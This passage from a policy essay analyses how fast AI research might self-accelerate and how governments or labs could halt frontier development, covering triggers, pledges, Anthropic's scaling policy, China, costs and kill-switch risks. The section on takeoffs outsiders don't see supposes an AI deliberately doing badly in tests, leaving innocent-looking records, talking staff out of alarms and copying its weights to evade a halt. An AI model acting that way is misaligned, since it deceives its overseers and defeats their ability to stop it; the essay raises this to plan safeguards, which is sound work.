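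speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Going two to three times as fast with the same compute would take four to nine times as much labour. The easiest improvements also run out sooner, so Cotra estimates the necessary gain at about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

If better models speed up researchers, who then build better models, the acceleration could feed on itself. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This would not require new chip factories, because the improvement would come from software. METR had already noted the possibility in its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), which cited economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. METR also noted that experts disagreed a good deal.

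The AI Futures Project's forecasts have shifted quickly. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted a takeoff during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

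By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had come to expect more capable AI, sooner. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

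METR's figures imply that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. That date is fragile because it rests on the few runs that matched an unexpected result, and particularly because the forecasters aren't sure why their model was wrong. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

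### What could keep it slow

In Cotra's own formula, if experiment compute stays fixed, a hundred times as much labour makes algorithms improve only ten times as fast, and less than that once the easy ideas are gone. Using the new algorithms also requires training a new model, which takes time. The Institute for Progress thinks that even full automation of AI research might only keep the present trend going, because each further improvement could take so much more work.

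Human review is another brake. In Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement, Favaro and Clark connect it to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets. If AI does 80% of the work 50 times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process goes only 4.6 times as fast. However fast the AI became, this could not rise above five. A company could exceed this limit by removing people from the process, which is roughly what full automation means, but it would lose the people most likely to notice a problem.

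AI might not be able to replace human AI researchers yet. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, but it may take months to find out whether a promising research direction works.

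Public evidence on whether AI capabilities are improving faster is mixed. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability. Three measures showed clear acceleration. A pair of straight lines fitted these three best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. That looks more like a single change of speed than continuing acceleration, although several curves that keep accelerating fitted nearly as well. All three measures largely concern programming or mathematics. The fourth, a set of coding tasks on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

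METR's measure shows a similar pattern for 2026. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that task length was growing about tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning grew to a sizable share of companies' compute. Doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold a year. Progress in public models therefore seems neither to have slowed as expected nor to have sped up much.

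The evidence for a recent acceleration comes mainly from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR put the growth of its capability scores since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but that reading is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included.

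This is enough evidence to plan for a takeoff lasting a few months, but not to assume one will happen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half and worries that some people are overreacting. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback in case things take longer.

### A takeoff that outsiders don't see

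Suppose that in March an unreleased model learns to run a company's research, and by May its successors are far more capable than anything on the market. The company would not need to release them. Customers, rivals and most officials would see only ordinary product updates, so a halt triggered by public evidence would begin after the jump in capability.

This problem is already beginning to appear. The acceleration at Anthropic shows up clearly only in unreleased models, and the redactions in METR's assessment keep most of the best evidence from outsiders. A company may also misjudge its own position. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and it overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation.

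A capable system could make all this worse by deliberately doing badly in tests, leaving innocent-looking records, or persuading staff that an alarm was false. If people did order a halt, it might already have copied its weights elsewhere or found a way to keep running. Confirming a danger would take longer if the system were disguising it, so the delays in the table would be too short. They could also grow during the takeoff as the system got better at hiding the danger.

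Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, so there may be no obvious last moment to act. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

A halt that waits for warning signs is useless, however well prepared, if a system can hide every sign until nobody can stop it. That is a lot to assume, because the system would have to become good at hiding before anyone caught it practising, and the systems that broke out of their test environments in 2026 left evidence. A system trying to hide would also still depend on large data centres, where people can cut the power as long as they control the building. The objection that a halt would come too late is most convincing for a takeoff that lasts weeks inside a company with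 poor monitoring.

### Starting from weaker evidence

One reply is to set the trigger further below the dangerous level, by an amount that can be calculated from the same growth formula. At the pace of progress in late 2026, a six-week process has to start when models reach 77% of the dangerous task length, and a 23-week process has to start at 36%. If progress were ten times faster, even the six-week process would have to start at 7%. Preparation therefore lets a government wait for better evidence, but in a very fast takeoff even a prepared government would have to act on almost none.

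The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start by roughly the time of the Automated Coder milestone. It also warns that more dangerous milestones may have passed by the time everyone agrees that Automated Coder has arrived, which is a good reason to choose a trigger that is easier to recognise. In early November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic said only that it might imminently meet its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its amended share filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, so a government that adopted a similar trigger would already have to act.

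An earlier trigger works well if the takeoff lasts a year or more, and can work for a takeoff of several months if there are evaluators inside the companies. It can handle a takeoff of weeks only if the halt begins before the takeoff does, which means accepting many more false alarms.

### Freezing first and investigating afterwards

Automating the first response removes the time people spend deciding. OpenAI's rule for suspicious activity allows about an hour between detection and a pause. Even at ten times the present pace, AI capabilities would grow by only about 0.3% in that hour. A freeze of a few days would give people time to confirm the danger while the system is stopped. The freeze could apply to one training run at first and widen only if the evidence of danger grew stronger.

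A prepared halt can act in time if a takeoff lasts weeks, and perhaps if it lasts days, provided that monitoring detects it. It offers no protection against a system that evades monitoring. This is a practical concern because evaluators found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

Under a stricter rule, a company's most capable internal models would stop helping with research at regular intervals, such as every two weeks, and start again only after outside evaluators had checked them. The stop would happen even if nobody had noticed a warning sign, and the company could not delay it by arguing about the evidence. The evaluators could still miss a hidden danger, but they would have a regular chance to look for it with the system stopped and its records available.

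### An interim deal before a treaty

A domestic freeze leaves foreign developers free to continue, and treaties are slow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and two more to come into force. Some people who work on AI policy therefore expect an emergency to be more like the 13-day Cuban missile crisis than an arms control negotiation. They would spend two to four weeks on a rough deal that gives negotiators about three months to work out a lasting one.

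The first deal would cover only the few data centres able to train the most dangerous models. Governments would check them with spies, satellites, export records and inspectors, since they wouldn't have time to learn to trust new devices. Few people work on verification today, but a president who took the danger seriously could bring in thousands. Supporters of an interim deal conclude that today's researchers should concentrate on what a government could use in the first weeks, such as inspection procedures and a list of questions a president would ask, and leave more elaborate technology until later.

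They are probably right about the first weeks. But money can't remove every delay. Licensed chips would take an estimated two to five years to develop, so a three-month interim deal would expire long before the chips were ready. Governments would have to renew the deal several times, keep data centres switched off, or accept weaker checks. Some work on technology that takes years to develop therefore still has to begin early.

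Negotiation would also take too long in the fastest takeoffs. During four weeks of talks, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by about a fifth at the present pace and almost sixfold at ten times that pace. The United States would do better to halt development at its own companies on the first day and negotiate afterwards, relying on its lead over China to give it time. An interim deal could then work in a takeoff lasting several months. In a takeoff lasting weeks, a deal would help only to keep others from catching up after the domestic halt had worked.

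### Slowing progress before the emergency

Limits that are already in force give every later step more time. If they reduced a tenfold acceleration to a threefold one, task lengths would grow 2.2-fold during a six-week delay instead of 14-fold. The AI Futures Project thinks institutions would also learn how to pace development by starting early, and that this would set a precedent. But its compute limits would add most of their extra time early, whereas in a fast takeoff that time is needed later.

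The nine-month rule suits this purpose better, because a new model could not help build its successor until nine months after its training ended. The cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next could repeat only about once every nine months, however capable the models became. Even the unprepared halt, which would take 23 weeks, would fit within one cycle.

This rule could stop a takeoff lasting only weeks from starting, which none of the other replies can be counted on to do. It depends on auditors catching any company that secretly uses a newer model. Without an international agreement, the United States could probably keep the rule in place for only about a year before China caught up. The rule also has to start before the danger is clear. A government that prepared it but waited for an emergency to impose it would lose most of this protection, so anyone who expects a takeoff within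 weeks has a reason to want some pacing now as well as the means to pause later.

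## Would the halt be used when it was needed?

The ability to halt frontier development within an hour would be of no use to a government if nobody gave the order. People who support a halt in advance are weighing distant losses against a distant danger. By the time a halt is needed, the losses are immediate and certain, while the danger is still only probable. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the planner will have reason to abandon it when the time comes to act.

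A president deciding on a halt would be watching share prices, and Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. The halt would also usually look needless afterwards. If a new model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping it is sensible, but nine times out of ten there would have been no catastrophe without the halt. Voters would then see only what they had lost because of it. Rival companies and governments can foresee this, and if they expect others to back out, they have less reason to prepare to halt their own development.

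### The game between laboratories

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to stop or continue. The table shows what each outcome is worth, first to A and then to B, on an arbitrary scale.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each get one point more by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer to stop together and get 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios described the laboratories' position as one.

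Now suppose each laboratory promises to stop for as long as it can verify that the other has stopped. If verification is perfect, neither can end up stopping alone, so either both stop or both race. Neither risks anything by promising this, because it has to stop only while the other does.

Verification won't be perfect, so a laboratory might secretly continue. If the other catches it in time, both go back to racing and get 1. If not, the cheat gets the full prize for continuing alone. Cheating doesn't pay if

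chance of getting caught > (prize − value of stopping together) ÷ (prize − value of racing)

With the numbers in the table, this is (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 1), so a one-in-three chance of getting caught is enough. The chance would have to be at least 82% if the prize were 12, and 98% if it were 100. Whoever continues alone near the point of recursive self-improvement might gain an enormous lead, so conditional promises are likely to be weakest at that point, when a halt matters most.

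The prize also depends on how dangerous the laboratories believe continuing would be. If both thought that whoever continued would probably lose control of its AI, continuing alone could be worth less than 3, and neither would be tempted to cheat. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore help sustain a halt as much as better inspections.

Conditional promises won't stop a rival that would rather race than stop together, perhaps because it thinks the danger is exaggerated or because stopping would leave it permanently in second place. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's latest rewrite of its safety policy, thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for this reason. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal post, he says that some companies not far behind the frontier would see any unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. But a rival in a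 prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of a unilateral pause. The model would fail if a rival kept going even when everyone else had verifiably offered to stop with it, and only a government could stop a company like that.

Agreement also becomes harder with more participants. If each of five developers had an independent 90% chance of joining, the chance that all five would join would be 59%. Adding two Chinese developers with the same odds would lower it to 48%.

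### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best evidence on whether a company would keep a promise to pause when pausing would hurt it comes from Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company could not keep up with its safety procedures.

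The promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was firm. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

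Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026, because it foresaw that keeping it might require a long pause, though it had not yet faced one. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Those thresholds were generally understood to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

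Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so a company that reached a threshold could not expect governments to make its rivals act too.
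- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

The policy also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic was therefore acting on a prediction about its rivals, several of which had adopted broadly similar policies.

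Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also regret losing a warning signal, since a company that gave up revenue by pausing would be hard to ignore. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They value the reports on overall risk that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months, though the company still largely judges itself.

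Their strongest criticism is that a company that blames a collective action problem should be pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic has since pushed harder, with its June essay on a pause mechanism and its draft bill, though the bill would not let the government stop training. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change mainly as a question of trust. Trust matters here because a conditional promise is useful only if rivals believe the company will keep it when they stop.

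Promises can still change what a company does. The same policy led Anthropic to activate stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025, although it was not sure the model required them. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved the same resistance to misuse without something like the policy. Those protections were demanding but manageable. Anthropic also paused some of its training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, months after dropping the promise. It seems willing to make moderate sacrifices for safety, with or without a promise, but there is no evidence that it would accept a long pause while rivals continued.

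### What Anthropic promises now

The July policy contains some narrower promises to delay development. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
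| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Rivals are close and some have weak safeguards | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

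The last row, which describes the race that most worries people, is the only one without a promise. The first two promises may already apply, because the policy defines a highly capable model by its threshold for automated research, and Anthropic said in November that it had met that threshold. But both promises also require good information about what rivals have built and how well they protect it, which is hard to get when companies keep their best models private.

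In June 2026 Anthropic went further, saying it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This addresses the objection that stopping alone is futile. However, the pause would depend on verification systems that do not exist yet, and Anthropic stated only an expectation, which is weaker than a commitment. When the company revised its policy five weeks later, none of the five listed changes made the June statement a commitment.

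A laboratory that offers to stop if the others do could make its offer more credible by saying which developers would have to stop, what proof it would accept, and how soon it would follow. Without those details, every laboratory could sincerely make the same offer and all of them could go on waiting. Naming a date on which everyone would stop together, provided that enough had signed up by then, would mean that no laboratory had to go first.

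Anthropic can also change the policy at any time. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic need only publish the new version by the day it takes effect. A policy that could be weakened only after a year's public notice would be much harder to abandon under pressure. But a year may be too long for a company that has discovered its policy is harmful, which is why Karnofsky prefers flexibility. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances and has written privately about what they might be, but he has little confidence that anyone could define them well enough for a commitment. What he has written may guide Anthropic's own decisions, but rivals cannot rely on conditions they haven't seen.

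### A pacing framework and a researchers' pledge

In September 2026 five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The laboratories would negotiate it jointly, and third parties could verify it independently. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the legislators argue that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to keep the race from causing a catastrophe, and that AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. They still want governments to act.

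The framework has the right structure for the game above because it combines a joint promise with outside checks. But the legislators do not say how fast development should go, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that cheated. They also cannot exempt the laboratories from federal competition law, so a joint agreement to slow down is legally risky.

The laboratories have since taken a few small steps towards cooperation. In the same month, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI saying that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures in November and, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's figures, said he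 was doing so in return, and offered to work on shared measures.

This kind of exchange can build trust, because each side gives up a little and can see whether the other does the same. Each side also gives up far less than it would by stopping a training run. In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on superintelligence but still wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

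Individual researchers could try to act where their employers won't. Under one proposed pledge, they would promise to leave capability work for a set number of months if enough of their peers at the other frontier laboratories made the same promise. A website would publish the number of pledges from each company without naming the companies. Once enough people had signed, they could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. Nobody would have to stop alone, and even if the pledge never took effect, the count would show how many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice.

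The proposal has no organiser yet, and researchers who took part could lose their jobs. Foreign staff in the United States on work visas could then have only 60 days to find a new sponsor, and Chinese researchers might face worse. The organisers would also have to confirm where people worked without revealing their identities to their employers. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for much less, and only a small minority of the laboratories' staff signed it.

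A walkout would also become less effective as AI systems took over more of the research. At present it might slow a company considerably, but a company with fully automated research could carry on without its staff. Researchers who want this option probably have to organise before they know whether they will need it.

### Would a pause give China the lead?

The most common political objection to an American pause is that China would use the time to catch up. Axios reports that US laboratories and policymakers fear this partly because Chinese open-weight models are already closing the gap. The objection is strong against a long pause by the United States alone. If China would need about a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a two-year halt would probably give China the lead.

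The worry that a rival country would catch up is a much weaker argument against a pause of a few weeks than against a long one, especially since stopping the leader also slows a follower that learns from the leader's models. An agreement that binds both countries would remove most of the remaining worry, if each could check that the other was complying.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that even its international halt would give up the American lead, but argues that racing towards superintelligence is riskier still. This argument persuades only people who think even the winner would probably lose control of the superintelligence. Someone who thinks that danger is small and fears Chinese dominance could reasonably reject it.

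Karnofsky argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw, because nobody can suspect it of asking for time to catch up. He uses this to argue against Anthropic pausing alone and falling behind, but it is also a reason for the United States to propose terms while it is still ahead.

The country in second place may see such an offer differently, since a freeze would preserve the leader's advantage. In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Chinese researchers responded sceptically to Anthropic's June essay. They point out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares three days before the essay, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, and that a reputation for safety could help it attract investors. Anthropic released two more powerful models five days after the essay. The researchers also cite reports that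 the US National Security Agency uses an Anthropic model and that the company's engineers help the agency design offensive cyber operations.

The Fudan researchers present the essay as a call to pause, although it asked for the option to pause, but their broader argument doesn't depend on that reading. They think no major state is inclined to restrain a technology it considers vital to its security, and that a pause that depends on companies' consent ignores how states compete. The article is one university centre's analysis, not the Chinese government's position. But it suggests that an American company is poorly placed to call for an international pause, and that China would want something in return for accepting one, perhaps assured access to the benefits of existing AI.

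After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement included this.

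None of this commits either country to slow down. The incident channel could still help with a halt, because governments that learn of the same accident at the same time are more likely to agree on how serious it is. Either government could also use it to make the first offer to stop. The talks have not yet covered the harder questions of what each side would stop and how the other would know it had stopped.

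### Can preparation make the decision easier?

Besides making a halt less disruptive, and so easier to order, preparation can change who has to act and what happens if nobody does.

Rehearsals would help most if they included the people who would decide whether to halt. Stock exchanges practise halting trading, but their circuit breakers trip automatically. A drill for an AI halt should present a president or a senior deputy with ambiguous test results, falling share prices and a report that a Chinese laboratory is three months behind. It could expose disagreements about what evidence would justify a halt while there is still time to settle them. It would probably not reproduce the fear of losing real money or a real race, so a leader who orders a halt in a drill might still refuse in an emergency.

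Delegating authority can make a larger difference. Suppose three officials each have an independent 60% chance of favouring a halt when the danger is real. If all three must agree, they order a halt only 22% of the time. If any one of them can order a short freeze, one is ordered 94% of the time. This also produces more false alarms. If each official would wrongly favour a freeze in 5% of safe cases, at least one would do so in 14% of them, so this power suits freezes of a few days better than long halts. Officials who work together would also tend to make the same mistakes, which would shrink the difference between the two rules. The authority should not go to someone whose main job is to promote the industry, given how reluctant the FAA was to ground an American aircraft.

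A policy's default affects what happens when people hesitate. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's old policy started with strict safeguards and let the company relax them if rivals fell short, whereas the new one starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. In theory, the safeguards depend on what rivals do under both policies, but Anthropic used to have to justify going ahead, and now someone has to make the case for stopping.

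Anthropic's experience also shows how a strict default can go wrong. Crossing a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. Karnofsky says this distorted its assessment of risk. If the people who judge the evidence also bear the losses from a halt, an automatic rule may make them reluctant to find that a threshold has been crossed, instead of reluctant to halt. Outside evaluators should therefore decide whether a threshold has been crossed, and the first consequence should be small enough that a company would be willing to report honestly.

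## What does readiness cost, and what harm could it do?

Outside evaluators need salaries every year, even if they never find a reason to pause development. A pause itself would cost far more, and some critics think the ability to order one would do harm even if nobody used it.

### The price of building, maintaining and using a halt

The best-documented cost is staffing. The Institute for Progress wants $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, based on a staff of 184, or about $457,000 per person. It calls this figure a minimum and expects that managing a response to automated AI research would take substantially more. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, recommended $50–100 million.

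Even several times that amount would be small by the industry's standards. Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) cites a Bank of America forecast that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle will spend about $795 billion on capital investments in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027. At the 2026 rate, they would spend $84 million in less than an hour.

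Monitoring hardware would probably cost more than staff, though the price is uncertain because much of the hardware is still experimental. If it added 1% to the cost of each chip, and an H100-equivalent costs $30,000, equipping the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would cost $6 billion.

The cost of carrying out a halt depends on how the chips are used during it. If a chip is useful for five years, each idle week wastes 1/260 of its price. Idling half of the roughly 6 million H100-equivalents that the five leading developers use would waste about $350 million a week. If an unprepared international halt meant switching off all 20 million H100-equivalents, it would waste about $2.3 billion a week, and customers would lose their services. One week's difference between the two would fund the center's proposed budget for 23 years.

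| Expense | Rough cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Building a cluster to test verification equipment | Tens of millions of dollars | Institute for Progress |
| Fitting monitoring equipment to existing chips | $6 billion | Illustration, at 1% of chip prices |
| Maintaining a government testing body | At least $84 million a year | Institute for Progress |
| Idling half of the leading developers' chips | $350 million a week | Illustration |
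| Switching off all AI chips | $2.3 billion a week | Illustration |

These estimates leave out lost growth, which investors care about most. Over a weekend in September 2026, several AI leaders, including Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and on Monday investors sold chip companies' shares most heavily. Chuck Carlson, who runs an investment firm, told Reuters that the real problem would start if companies cancelled chip orders and data centre construction. Erik Kratz, another investor, thought a credible safety framework could make long-term investment in AI easier to justify.

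The economist Wolfers (2026) thinks these sums are too small to matter. *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* equates all the investment in AI with a year or two of economic growth, and puts the possible gains and losses from AI in the quadrillions of dollars. This is a good answer to people who worry about idle chips. But if the gains are that large, delaying them is expensive too, and that delay is probably the main cost of a long halt.

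The Institute for Progress lists new cures among the possible benefits of advanced AI but does not estimate how many people would die because of a delay. A rough upper limit for a one-year halt is 60 million, about the number of people who die each year and 0.75% of the 8 billion people alive. This assumes that AI could eventually prevent all of these deaths and that the halt would delay this by a full year. Counting only people alive today, the halt would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the world's 10 million or so annual cancer deaths, a cut of about 0.01 points would be enough. People who think a halt would not affect the risk, or would increase it, would still have reason to oppose one.

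### Could a government misuse the power?

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that a pause would not work, and that if it did, it would involve "systematic surveillance and control of [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide". It also fears that security agencies will start treating AI as a weapon. The US government once classified encryption as a weapon and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians, partly to protect its own ability to spy. In June 2026 an executive order created a classified process for deciding which frontier models the government should review before release. The reviews are voluntary, but a company might find it hard to refuse one if the government could halt its work.

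The amount of surveillance a pause requires depends on its rules. Enforcing MIRI's limit of 16 undeclared chips would require far more surveillance than enforcing a rule for the largest data centres, so the objection to surveillance is much stronger against a decades-long worldwide halt than against a short American one.

The AI Futures Project concedes that a ceiling on assessed risk is easier to abuse than equal compute limits, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. Under compute limits, investigators could more easily catch an official who took a bribe to overlook a violation.

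Equal rules can still have unequal effects. If every company had to use 70% of its compute for customers, Google could comply fairly easily, while a laboratory with nothing to sell would have to rent out most of its chips or leave them idle. A government that disliked that laboratory might choose the rule for this reason.

Governments can also misuse the powers they already have. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June without publishing its order or the legal basis for it. A law that required written findings, expiry dates and court review would leave less room for abuse, provided it replaced the looser powers instead of adding to them.

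### A switch that attackers could use

PauseAI, a group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, would have one authority hold the cryptographic keys to AI chips and license companies to use the chips. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* notes that ASML's most advanced lithography machines already have remote kill switches, mainly in case someone invades Taiwan. Using the switches would stop factories from making new advanced chips, including many for phones, but would not affect AI chips already in use.

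An attacker who stole a licensing system's signing key could forge licences and keep a hidden data centre running through a halt. This risk is realistic, since hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key in 2023 and used it to read email at the US State and Commerce departments. An attacker could also stop the authority from issuing licences, and chips around the world would shut down as theirs expired. An accident could do the same. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

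Any licensing system that can stop chips quickly is also vulnerable to sudden outages. Suppose licences last 30 days and expire on evenly spread dates. A government that ordered a halt would stop only about 23% of chips in the first week, and attackers who disabled the licensing server for a week would stop the same share. With one-day licences, either could stop every chip within a day. Chips could instead keep running until they received a stop order, but then an owner could defeat the halt by disconnecting them from the network.

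Splitting the key would make it harder to steal. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of stealing each of five parts and needed three of them, the chance of success would fall from 10% to under 1%. If different governments held the parts, no single government could misuse the key, but they might be slower to agree on a halt.

These dangers are a good reason not to rush licensed chips into use, but they don't apply to most readiness measures. A government can halt domestic development without a central switch by sending orders to cloud companies and data centres. This is slower than a remote shutdown, but an attacker would have to break into many companies to cause the same halt.

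### Would the rules protect the companies that asked for them?

Critics of a slowdown worry that it would strengthen the frontier laboratories just as others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Many suspect that the laboratories want this outcome. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse".

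Anthropic's June essay drew particular suspicion because the company had just filed to sell shares. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the essay was a genuine call to slow down. The timing is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, because a company about to sell shares gains from a reputation for caution but could lose a great deal from a real pause. Reuters reports that a forced pause could raise questions about the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI. In any case, asking for preparation demands little of a company, since nobody has to stop.

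Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better argument, one that works even if Amodei is sincere. Karpf agrees that commercial pressure could cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning. This objection is a reason to keep companies from writing the rules or choosing their own evaluators, but not a reason for the government to remain unprepared.

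Amodei has said repeatedly that regulation should place fewer hurdles on smaller companies that are not at the frontier, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. This would help start-ups but not companies just behind the leaders, which would face more hurdles as they caught up.

For those companies, the design of the halt matters more. A ban on training would preserve the leader's advantage while it lasted, whereas a ceiling on capability would make the leader wait while others caught up. OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity are ceilings of this kind, so they could weaken the leaders' position. But a company would have to pay for any safeguards needed to pass each limit, and large companies can afford those more easily.

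### Why cheaper halts may end in bigger jumps

If chips and algorithms improve during a halt, progress could jump when it ends. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" and worries about it most under international agreements, which could last much longer than an American pause. Its *AI 2040* scenario therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which a country that broke the agreement would risk losing its chips.

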